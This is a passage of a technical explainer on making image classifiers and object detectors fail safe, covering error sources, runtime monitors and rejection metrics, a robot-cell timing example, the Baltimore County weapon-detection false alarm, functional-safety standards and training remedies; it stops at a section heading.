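# Designing AI recognition models to resist false recognition and fail safe

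## Why recognition models give wrong answers, and what failing safe means

An image recognition model labels what is in a picture. An image classifier gives the whole picture one label, while an object detector draws a box round each object it finds and labels each box. Developers build both kinds by showing a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal weights until its labels mostly match theirs, rather than by writing rules. Here, "recogniser" means either kind of model, and "misrecognition" means any wrong answer from one: reporting an object that is not there, missing an object, or mistaking one thing for another.

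Misrecognition becomes a safety problem when a machine acts on the answer. In a hypothetical fenced work cell, a detector uses an overhead camera and must stop an industrial robot's arm when a person walks in. If the detector misses the person, the arm keeps moving. If it reports a person who is not there, production stops unnecessarily, which costs money and, if it happens often enough, tempts somebody to switch the camera off.

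No known training method eliminates such errors. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* advises designers to treat a learned model as an unreliable component that may be wrong at any time, for unforeseeable reasons, and to design the rest of the system accordingly.

### How a recogniser arrives at an answer

A classifier works from a fixed list of N classes, which its developers settle before training. For each picture the last layer of the network computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into numbers that look like probabilities. If zᵢ is the raw score of class i, its softmax output is

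pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_N))

The outputs each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The classifier returns the class with the largest output. That output commonly also serves as the confidence score, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right.

Suppose a toy classifier for the robot cell has three classes, person, robot arm and pallet, and computes raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for a picture. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Softmax divides each by their sum, which gives 93.6% for person, 4.7% for robot arm and 1.7% for pallet. Subtracting ten from every score gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the percentages unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The lower scores could easily belong to a picture that resembles none of the three classes, but softmax would still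 give 93.6% for person because it only compares the classes with one another.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) attributes much of the trouble with unfamiliar objects to this closed list of classes. However strange the picture, the network gives some class the highest probability. The paper reports that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce probabilities spread thinly enough for a simple threshold to catch them. In its examples, the network labels a photograph of rocks as a baseball and a fish from outside the list as a hammerhead shark.

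The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Warden's *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* describes a plant disease app that mistook a computer keyboard for a damaged crop. Earlier, when he handed people a demonstration phone, they would point it at a plate and it would display "toilet seat", because the model's 1,000 categories included toilet seats but not plates. The model had been trained as if every picture belonged to one of those categories, so it never learned to answer "I don't know". An extra class for everything else would need training examples, and as Bendale and Boult point out, no training set can include every kind of thing missing from the list.

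Another repair changes the output function. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning*, a method for coping with unknown classes, replaces softmax with a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which scores each class separately. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 would all give outputs below 0.3%. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) explains that every class can then reject the input independently. The network is no longer forced to choose a class, but it can still compute a high raw score for a strange object, and networks are often overconfident in this way.

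An object detector also locates objects. As *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes, the network usually produces boxes with classification scores, discards every box whose score falls below a set threshold, and outputs the rest, each with a class label and a confidence score. Training teaches the detector to find objects of the listed classes and ignore everything else, including background, so it can err in two ways on an unknown object, by giving it the label of a listed class or by missing it.

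A detector can return no boxes, whereas a classifier must always return a class. This does little to make the robot cell safer, because an empty list of boxes still means "nobody is there". The detector returns the same empty list when the cell is empty and when a worker crouching under a tarpaulin scores just below the threshold.

Whether a predicted box counts as correct depends on a convention. Evaluators compute intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area the two cover. Most accept a ratio of at least 0.5. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) required at least 0.7 for a detector that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. They also counted a whole image as wrong if the detector produced even one spurious box or missed one runway. A detector's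 error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how errors were counted.

### Four sources of misrecognition

Many wrong answers come from ordinary pictures. A network learns the correlations in its training data, including accidental ones. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of classifiers that label dogs in snow as wolves. They rely on the background, even though both animals are among their categories and nothing is wrong with the photograph. Such errors also cluster around particular kinds of input. The same chapter imagines an obstacle detector for a driverless train that has an average accuracy of 99.99 percent but consistently misses wheelchair users. A trained model will mostly repeat a mistake when it receives the same input again, so its average accuracy does not measure the risk to a particular person in front of the camera.

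When a model meets an unknown object, none of the labels it can return is correct. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, cites a driving network trained on street scenes whose categories do not include dogs, so the network has no correct label for a dog crossing the road. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied unknowns close to a known class, using images of birds and aircraft, among others. They found that recognisers widely accept these look-alikes with high confidence, and that a stronger encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, can increase the risk.

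Recognition models can also fail on familiar objects when the images are degraded or changed. Dario and colleagues ran their runway detector, a small network suited to real-time use on board, on 2,212 synthetic landing images and found errors on 20% of them. When they corrupted the images, the share with errors rose to 29% with the heaviest simulated fog, 62% with the strongest defocus blur and 82% with the strongest sensor noise. A sharp image can also differ from the training data in what it shows. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. A noise filter or a spare camera may help with a faulty sensor, but neither helps with a change in what people wear.

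The remaining source of wrong answers is deliberate manipulation. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a hammerhead shark that a network labels as a scuba diver after nearly invisible changes to the pixels. Attackers can also alter the physical scene. Black lines painted on a road can be mistaken for lane markings, and *Planning for Mistakes* describes a sticker on a station platform that an obstacle detector consistently mistakes for an obstacle, which blocks the train. Because the attacker chooses the inputs, a model with 99.99 percent accuracy in testing can be wrong most of the time under attack.

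The boundaries between these sources are not sharp (a cow on a beach could count as an ordinary picture or a changed one), and an input from any of them can still get a correct answer. The runway detector still handled 71% of the images correctly in the heaviest fog, and it failed on many clear ones. An out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, is therefore a reason to suspect a wrong answer but far from proof of one. Distinguishing the sources is useful for choosing a remedy. Cleaning up the image and trying again makes sense if fog is the cause, but it is pointless if the object is unknown, and the system then has to act without a correct label.

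### Recognition errors in 2026

The newest models still have these problems with vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 large language models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Most of the questions come with an image, and the models answer in free text, so a closed list of classes cannot explain their failures.

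On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a stricter score credits a model with a family only if it answers every variant correctly on every repeat. The same five models averaged 86% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When at least one correct answer in four tries was enough, they reached 100%. The models could do the tasks but not every time, and a person standing next to a robot would care about that consistency.

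Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that this 73% includes 31% for misjudged position, direction or path and 23% for miscounted objects. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so its scores probably exaggerate how often such models fail on everyday pictures.

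Other benchmarks show similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, classified 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. It found that 53% were failures of perception, and that misidentifying an object, person or role made up 20% of the total. Before an update added results for GPT-6-Astra, *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that all eight models tested failed the same 461 of its 2,876 items (16%) in all three runs. This result is the most worrying for anyone who plans to use one model to check another, because it suggests common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail on the same input.

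### What it means to fail safe

Recognition errors will happen, so the designer has to decide how the machine responds to them. Safety engineering has terms for this, but people use them loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compares how dozens of publications use these terms, identifies contradictions, and proposes stricter definitions. It defines a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

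A system is fail-safe if, when it fails, it gives up its normal function and moves to a well-defined safe state. For example, when the cable that controls the arm of an old railway semaphore signal breaks, gravity returns the arm to "danger", and trains stop.

Fail-silent usually describes a component of a larger system that delivers no output when it fails. An example is a computer unit that runs the same calculation on two processors and transmits nothing if their results differ. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out of their scheme, partly because silence from a component that should transmit constantly already carries information.

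A fail-operational system keeps its full function after a failure. For example, a car's electronic steering with two motors on the steering rack is fail-operational against the loss of one motor if either motor alone can supply all the torque the specification requires. If the remaining motor supplies less torque than that but can still steer the car safely, the steering is only fail-degraded.

These labels always refer to a particular failure. Stolte and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. A robot cell that stops when the camera cable breaks is fail-safe against a broken cable, but that does not make it fail-safe against a missed person. They also cite Kopetz, a writer on real-time systems, for the point that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. In the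 cell, the safe state is a stationary arm, so no detector output, however cautious, is itself a safe state.

When a semaphore's cable breaks, the break itself puts the signal in its safe state, so nobody has to detect it. A recogniser that misses a person, by contrast, has run exactly as built, and its wrong answer looks like any other answer. The system therefore needs a way to tell suspect answers from sound ones, such as a runtime monitor, which checks the recogniser's inputs, inner workings or outputs during use. The system then withholds any answer that fails the check. This is called rejection, and it makes the recogniser behave like a fail-silent component on the errors that the check catches.

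Whether withholding a faulty output prevents harm depends on the rest of the system. In a car with two steering motors, a faulty motor can safely shut off because the other one still steers. With only one motor, the car would lose its steering. Suppose a monitor in a robot cell rejects the detector's answer for an image in which it missed a person. If the robot's controller treats a missing answer as an order to stop, the arm halts and production is delayed by a few seconds. But if the programmer wrote the controller to reuse the last accepted answer, which was "nobody here", the arm keeps moving even though the log records a caught error.

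A system's fallback is what it does after a rejection, and many machines have no easy one. Self-driving cars usually either hand control back to a human or brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues observe that handing back control can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that hard braking may be unsafe on a highway. Whether a fallback is safe also depends on the surroundings. Other drivers may have to adapt to a car that pulls over, which is why Stolte and colleagues hold that one can judge whether a state is safe only by considering the neighbouring systems too. The surroundings help driverless trains, which usually run on fenced track with screen doors at the platforms, so many errors by their obstacle detectors harm nobody.

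### Counting the errors caught and the answers lost

Any realistic check that rejects wrong answers also rejects some right ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that a recogniser gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and that a check then rejects 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 120 of the right ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
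| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, a system accepts the recogniser's answer on 800, of which 20 are wrong, and its check rejects 120 right answers. Coverage, the share of inputs on which the system accepts the answer, is 80%. Selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 2.5% (20 of 800). Residual hazard, the share of all inputs on which the system accepts a wrong answer, is 2%. Availability cost, the share of all inputs on which the check rejects a right answer, is 12%.

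The last two terms come from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), along with a third, safety gain. Dario and colleagues define safety gain as the share of all images on which the monitor catches an error, here 80 of 1,000, or 8%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the recogniser's error rate without the monitor, which is 10% in the table.

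Selective risk and residual hazard count the same 20 errors but divide them by different totals. A useless check that rejects 200 of the 1,000 images at random would remove, on average, 20 wrong answers and 180 right ones. Residual hazard would fall from 10% to 8%, but selective risk would stay at 10% because the accepted answers are no more trustworthy than before. Rejecting every image would bring residual hazard to zero, at an availability cost of 90%.

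In the robot cell, the check would reject 12% of right answers. At ten images a second, that is more than one every second, so the robot would hardly move if every rejection stopped the arm.

Dario and colleagues ran three monitors at once on their runway detector and reduced the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, at an availability cost of 31.1%. It follows that the system accepted about 59% of the images, and that 17.7% of the accepted answers were still wrong. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left a residual hazard of about 12%, so most of the improvement came from accepting fewer answers and little came from picking out the wrong ones. The researchers judge the remaining availability too low for safety-critical use.

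## Deciding which errors are dangerous and what the safe state is

The same wrong answer can be harmless in one machine and fatal in another. A phone that files a picture of a person under "furniture" mildly annoys its owner, but the same mistake by a detector mounted above a moving robot arm may kill somebody. Designers therefore start from the possible harm and work back to what the recogniser must do, ideally before training it.

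*Safety*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Planning for Mistakes*, borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to explain why a better model is not enough. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it bursts, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas early prevents the explosion even when the walls are thin. Improving a recogniser's accuracy is like thickening the walls, because errors become rarer but each one can still do harm.

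The chapter divides safety work into four steps: identify the hazards, find their root causes, design a mitigation for each, and gather evidence that the mitigations work.

### Tracing hazards to misrecognitions

A hazard is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. In the robot cell, the main hazard is the arm moving while a person is within its reach. The detector missing a person is not a hazard in this sense, because a miss hurts nobody while the arm is parked.

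Engineers can trace the causes in two directions. Backward analysis starts from the hazard and looks for everything that could produce it, often by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that branches from the hazard down to its possible causes. For the robot cell, the branches might include these:

- The detector returns no box for the person.
- It returns a box but labels the person as a pallet, and the controller ignores pallets.
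- It places the box outside the danger zone.
- The camera has frozen, and the detector is correctly labelling an old picture.
- The detector is right, but the arm's brakes are worn.

Only the first three causes are misrecognitions. A perfect detector would still leave the frozen camera and the worn brakes.

Forward analysis starts from a component and traces the effects of each way it can fail. Suppose the detector reports a person who is not there. The arm stops, but it may be holding a heavy part over the floor, and a technician has to walk in and restart it. Frequent false stops would send more people into the cell. An engineer who began with "the arm hits somebody" might miss this. *Safety* suggests alternating between the two directions and using accident reports from similar systems as starting points, but warns that no technique finds every hazard.

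The usual way to rank hazards is to multiply the likelihood of an accident by the severity of the harm, and rough categories such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are normally enough. The likelihood depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard as well as on the recogniser's error rate. A detector that misses people in one image out of 100 is far less dangerous in a robot cell that people enter twice a shift than in one where somebody works beside the arm all day.

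### Six applications compared

For each dangerous error, the designer needs to choose a safe state and estimate the consequences of entering it when nothing is wrong.

| Application | Dangerous error | Safe state | Cost of entering it needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian braking | Missing a pedestrian in the car's path | Car stationary, or slow enough to stop in time | The car behind may run into it |
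| Robot cell | Missing a person within the arm's reach | Arm stationary | Lost production, and people entering to restart the arm |
| Runway detection | Reporting a runway in the wrong place | Aircraft climbs away and makes another approach | Fuel, delay and a second landing attempt |
| Face-recognition door | Taking a stranger for an employee | Door locked from outside but free to open from inside | An employee waits or uses a badge |
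| Cancer screening | Missing a tumour | A radiologist reads the scan and orders more tests if in doubt | Staff time, worry and sometimes an unnecessary biopsy |
| Weapon detection | Missing a gun, or sending armed police to someone without one | None covers both errors; the nearest is a prompt human check before anyone acts | Lost seconds if the gun is real |

A state that is safe against one hazard can be dangerous in another. Locking the door keeps a stranger out, but a door locked on both sides could trap everyone in the building during a fire. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop the way an arm can, so its safe state is another manoeuvre, which needs fuel and a working crew.

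The available time also limits the choice of safe state. A radiologist can recheck a scan the next day, but a person walking into the robot cell would reach the arm before anyone could check the camera image and press a button, so the stop has to be automatic.

Even when each false alarm does little harm, the harm can add up, and the total matters when designers set a rejection threshold. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* describes the scanners at the entrances of 27 Baltimore City high schools. About 30% of 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert, or roughly 4,200 alerts, nearly all for items such as laptops and drink containers. School officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. If staff respond to an alert by looking in a bag, a false alarm briefly delays a student, but the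 harm is much greater if armed police respond.

### The Baltimore County false alarm

Designers can usually treat an alarm as the cautious choice in a robot cell. In other settings an alarm can create the danger, as one did at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025.

The county's schools use Omnilert software that searches images from existing security cameras for objects resembling firearms. Omnilert staff review the alerts that reach a set threshold and forward those that look real. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the district's own safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and notify the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations for information only.

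That evening Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside the school with friends after football practice and had been eating a bag of crisps. The software flagged him as possibly carrying a gun, with a probability of 90%, according to a lawsuit that he and three other students filed in November 2026. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand rather than to the bag alone. Omnilert's reviewers made the same mistake. A company spokesman told The Banner that they verified the image and forwarded it because it closely resembled a gun being held.

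The district's timeline puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. Up to this point the layers of checking had worked, because these reviewers caught an error that the software and the first reviewers had made.

At 7:17 the school's principal reported the original alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first officer to arrive, at 7:23, was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. Body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching the students, and they found no gun.

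The inspector general described how a cancelled alert could still bring the police. Five people from the school system and ten from the police department had received the alert. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says instead that the principal overrode the cancellation. No court has yet settled the matter.

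The failure at Kenwood resembles that of a robot controller that keeps using an old answer. The reviewers withdrew the alert, but copies stayed on people's phones, and one copy was enough to start an armed response. The school system loses control of alert notifications once law enforcement is involved, according to the inspector general's report as described in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. A robot arm that stops by mistake can start again a few seconds later, but nobody can reliably call back police officers who are already on their way and expect a gunman.

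Several proposed remedies therefore leave the recogniser unchanged and change who receives its alerts. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team, and its safety director told The Banner that it had had no false positives. That is one official's statement about a smaller district, and rerouting alerts doesn't by itself make the software more accurate, but it does mean that fewer people can act on a mistake. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes on its page *Omnilert* that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. It also wants officers to know when a call began with an AI alert.

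Making the software less sensitive would not solve the problem, because missing a real gun can be deadly too. Omnilert calls a missed gun the worst possible outcome and says it therefore sends anything that could be a firearm for human review. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a separate lawsuit over a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, in which an injured student alleges that the company's system was running and failed to detect the handgun.

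Matthews also reports the inspector general's figures. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts it forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same period, that is fewer than one flagged object in 2,500. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all were plain mistakes. Even so, at that rate an unconfirmed alert is a good reason to check the camera but not to send armed officers.

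### The time budget of the robot cell

A safe state is only useful if the machine can reach it before the harm occurs. In the invented robot cell, the camera takes ten images a second, a person walks in at 1.6 m/s, and the arm stops moving 0.9 s after the person crosses the boundary. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 m. The 0.9 s might break down as follows (the times are illustrative):

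| Stage | Time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image, at worst | 0.1 s | 0.16 m |
| Running the detector | 0.1 s | 0.16 m |
| Passing the stop command to the arm | 0.1 s | 0.16 m |
| Braking the arm | 0.6 s | 0.96 m |
| Total | 0.9 s | 1.44 m |

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the international standard for how far a safeguard must be from the danger it protects against. ISO (2024) published the current third edition in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives its formula as

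S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance in millimetres, K is the approach speed of a person or body part, and T is the response time of the whole system. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the protective device before it reacts, and Z stands for supplements that depend on the application. K is 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for arms and hands. A designer who starts with 2,000 mm/s may switch to 1,600 mm/s if the resulting distance is over 500 mm, as it is here.

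So the speed in the example is right, but 1.44 m is only the K × T term. If the other two terms added up to 0.5 m, the boundary would need to be 1.94 m from the danger zone. DGUV, Germany's umbrella body for statutory accident insurance, uses the same walking speed for three-dimensional detection zones and also requires the supplements. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 2.7 m before the arm stopped.

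T is harder to determine for a recogniser than for a light curtain, a row of beams that reacts whenever something blocks one. The 0.9 s figure assumes that the detector finds the person in the first image. Each image in which it misses the person adds 0.1 s to T and 16 cm to the distance. To avoid false stops, a designer might also require a person to appear in three images in a row before the arm halts. Even if the detector never missed anybody, this would raise T to 1.1 s and the distance to 1.76 m, which a small cell may not have room for.

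ISO excludes safeguards used solely for sensing presence from the formula's scope, so the formula suits a camera that watches for someone crossing a boundary, but not one that only checks whether the cell is empty before a restart. ISO also excludes risks such as ejected material and falls due to gravity. If the stationary arm could drop what it is holding, the designer has to treat that as a separate hazard with its own safe state.

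### Which component carries the safety duty

The designer next has to decide which component must work for the person to be safe. This decision is part of functional safety. The field's general international standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. At higher levels, dangerous failures must be rarer and the development rules are stricter.

Learned models fit badly into this scheme. Morikawa and Matsubara point out in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) that nobody can fully specify what such a model should do with every input, or trace a requirement to particular weights. Engineers cannot test its inner workings exhaustively, and they must validate the whole model again after any retraining. The model can therefore give wrong answers even if its developers followed every rule. When the paper appeared,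 most functional safety standards did not recommend such models for safety-critical systems. Current standards and laws belong to the final safety argument.

The paper is an early proposal for closing this gap and describes five safety concepts. Morikawa and Matsubara score each one from 0 to 3 on development work, hardware cost, difficulty and rework after retraining, so a lower total is better. The scores are rough judgements rather than measurements.

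**An independent monitor** takes over responsibility for safety from the model. It watches for danger from outside the model, and stops the machine or substitutes a safe output. Designers must show that the monitor and the model will not fail from a shared cause, and that a failure in one cannot spread to the other. The monitor then has to meet the SIL originally assigned to the model, and the model needs only ordinary quality management. Morikawa and Matsubara consider this the most applicable concept in practice and give it 7 points, mainly because of the extra hardware.

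The monitor has to detect the danger, which is difficult. One that checks only the detector's output cannot distinguish an empty cell from one where the detector missed a person. A laser scanner across the entrance would detect the person, but it would also stop the arm for every pallet. If the designer then lets the camera overrule the scanner for pallets, safety depends on the camera again.

The concept requires at least three redundant models to share the task, running on sufficiently independent hardware or software elements, each able to detect its own faults and shut itself off. The models should use different kinds of input, or have different designs, training data and development teams. The idea comes from the car safety standard ISO 26262, which treats three or more simultaneous independent faults as too unlikely to need a safeguard.

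That reasoning works for hardware parts because they seldom fail. Recognition models fail much more often, and Morikawa and Matsubara leave open whether redundancy can reduce their errors in the same way. If three models each missed 1% of people independently, all three would miss the same person once in a million times. But models often fail on the same pictures, as those in *HumanSightBench* did, and then their miss rates can't simply be multiplied. The concept is also the most expensive, at 11 points.

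**An assessed development process** bases trust in the model on how people build it. Developers record evidence for every step, from choosing the training data to approving changes, and explain it to an independent assessor. Morikawa and Matsubara adapt their process from Automotive SPICE, a widely used framework for car software. They also examine four explanation tools, including LIME, which shows how a model reached a particular output. None fully covers specification, traceability or internal testing. A well-documented process can prevent careless mistakes, but it cannot measure how often the finished detector will miss a person. The concept scores 7.

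**A measured dangerous failure rate** does supply a number. Morikawa and Matsubara borrow the method from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people. The probability P that the output stays within a safe range must satisfy

P > 1 − L/D

where L is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of times per hour that the machine depends on the answer. Suppose people enter the robot cell four times an hour and the design must meet SIL 3, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. L/D is then 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the system may fail on at most one entry in 40 million. This matches the figure that Morikawa and Matsubara give for SIL 3.

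Their example is a model that estimates distance, with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation were 10 cm, the safe range would have to extend about 56 cm on either side of the true distance to meet that figure. This assumes that errors still follow the normal distribution more than five standard deviations out, where there is almost no data to check it. The distribution also doesn't cover people the model fails to detect, so a designer would have to count misses directly. Showing such a low miss rate with 95% confidence would take about 120 million independent entries without a single miss, or more than 3,000 years at four an hour. The concept scores only 5 points because it needs no extra hardware, but for a detector in a demanding role, the obstacle is measuring the error rate.

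**Proof from use** relies on a record of past operation with exactly the same software and processor. The record must be long, for example a year or more under IEC 61508, and must meet a minimum number of operations and a limit on failures. Morikawa and Matsubara call this the cheapest and easiest concept, also with 5 points. But a new product has no record, and retraining the model to correct a known weakness means starting the record again. A good year in one factory is also weak evidence for another factory with different lighting and work clothes.

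Morikawa and Matsubara favour combining explanation tools with a measured failure rate, largely because this could reduce development costs. With that approach, the number that is hardest to prove for the robot cell would remain unproven. As described so far, the cell has only a camera, so safety depends on the whole chain from the lens to the brakes. Engineers can develop the controller and brakes to a SIL by established methods, but the detector is the weak part. Its designer can train it to miss fewer people and add checks that reject more of its wrong answers. If that is not enough, the cell needs another sensor that fails for different reasons.

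## Training the model to make fewer false recognitions

The designer of the robot cell can improve the detector itself before adding other equipment. Most methods change either the training images or how training counts mistakes. Each works against only some kinds of misrecognition, and some make the detector worse at recognizing ordinary images.

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get more wrong. For a classifier, the usual loss on one image is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the softmax output for the correct class. For the toy classifier that gave 93.6% to "person" and 4.7% to "robot arm", the loss is about 0.07 if the picture shows a person and about 3.1 if it shows a robot arm. The training software averages the loss over many images and adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the average.

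### Rare conditions and look-alikes

An average hides rare cases during training too, as it did for the train's obstacle detector that missed wheelchair users. If only 100 of the cell's 100,000 training images show somebody crouching, missing all 100 barely raises the average loss, so training does little to correct those misses. Ferreira and colleagues point out that rare conditions are usually scarce in training data because any data set covers only a small part of what can happen.

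The obvious remedy is to train the model on more pictures of the rare condition. Developers can stage or simulate new ones, or use the few they have more often. For the cell, the pictures could show people crouching, carrying large boxes, standing half behind a pallet, or wearing overalls the colour of the floor.

Look-alikes are harder to train against. If a coat on a hook keeps stopping the arm, the developers can add pictures of hanging coats, labelled as not a person. But the new pictures may also teach the detector to miss some people wearing coats. Warden describes a dog breed that is missing from a classifier's list but looks nearly identical to a listed one. Training the model to reject the unlisted breed will probably make it reject many correct matches as well. The developers therefore also need to add pictures of people in the same coats, and then test separately for missed people.

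Choosing training images carefully can matter more than having a large number of them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test pictures with noise, blur, overlaid patterns, inserted objects and changes of artistic style. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images a model labelled correctly before the change but incorrectly after it. The largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest average rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models came close with about 155 times as much training data. The two families also differ in design and training method, so the comparison suggests that selection helps but can't show how much.

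Adding rare cases to the training data can make a model report them too often. According to Warden, a network's outputs behave as if each class were as common in use as it was in training, so an animal classifier trained on penguins will falsely report some in the Amazon jungle. Suppose half the cell's training images contain a person, but only one in 100 production images does. An output of 90% that was accurate on the training mix then corresponds to a real probability of about 8%. The designer can correct for this with the true frequencies, but an 8% chance that a person is present is still a good reason to stop a moving arm.

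### Augmentation against blur, noise and weather

Developers can also make new training images by altering old ones, a method called augmentation. The alterations, such as blurring a picture, darkening it or adding simulated fog, must leave its correct label unchanged. The model then trains on both the original and the altered copy. This mainly reduces errors on degraded images, such as the runway detector's errors in fog and blur.

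Blur harms recognition so much partly because it removes fine detail, and networks rely heavily on texture. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research by Geirhos and colleagues for this link. A network trained on blurred copies of images has to rely more on outlines and large shapes, which survive blurring.

*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tests a related method, which applies the denoising to a model's internal representation of the picture instead of to the pixels. On one benchmark of questions about images, heavy noise lowered the ordinary model's score from 61.9 to 57.4, a loss of 4.5 points. With the extra training, the score fell from 63.5 to 60.4, a loss of 3.1 points, so about two-thirds of the loss remained. The training improved scores on corrupted images on all 11 benchmarks, for noise, blur, weather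 and digital damage.

Augmentation works best against changes that resemble the ones in training. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained ResNet50, an older and fairly small network, with semi-transparent geometric patterns overlaid on half of its training images. The retrained networks recognised images better under patterns with new shapes, but not under patterns with new colours. Six human volunteers averaged above 93% accuracy at every pattern strength tested.

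Training on random alterations also gives little protection against deliberate ones. In *PRBench* (2025), training on random noise made networks more resistant to it, but their accuracy stayed close to zero when an attacker could choose the most damaging change within a size limit. An image can be changed in so many ways that random sampling almost never finds the worst changes.

### A "none of these" class and outlier exposure

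Augmentation doesn't help with objects that belong to none of the model's classes. The simplest remedy is to add a class for everything else. Warden lists the decisions this requires, including which objects to put in the class, how many of each, and what share of the training data they should make up. None of these decisions has a standard answer. He also suggests running a separate model before the main classifier to check whether the scene is of a supported kind, which is a form of runtime monitoring.

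Outlier exposure keeps the original list of classes. Its developers add a second set of images that show none of the listed objects, and train the network to spread its output evenly over the classes for those images. The total loss is

L = (average of −ln p over the labelled images) + λ × (average of −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N over the unrelated images)

where N is the number of classes and λ sets how much the unrelated images count. The added term is smallest when every output equals 1/N. With three classes, outputs of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% for an unrelated image give a value of 2.40, while equal outputs of 33.3% give 1.10. Training therefore pushes the network towards equal outputs on such images, and a simple threshold on the largest output can then reject them.

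*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant that adds several reject classes to the network. These classes learn the features of outliers in a self-supervised step, so nobody has to label the outliers by hand.

Both approaches help with clearly unrelated objects, such as the keyboard that a plant app mistook for a damaged crop, but they are weaker against look-alikes. A network can learn to separate factory scenes from holiday photographs without learning to tell a worker from a mannequin. The measured benefit depends heavily on which unknown objects are in the test, so the designer should test with objects from the site where the model will be used.

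In the robot cell, a worker under a tarpaulin may look so unlike the people in the training images that the network outputs "none of these", so the controller has to stop the robot when it receives that output.

### Label hierarchies

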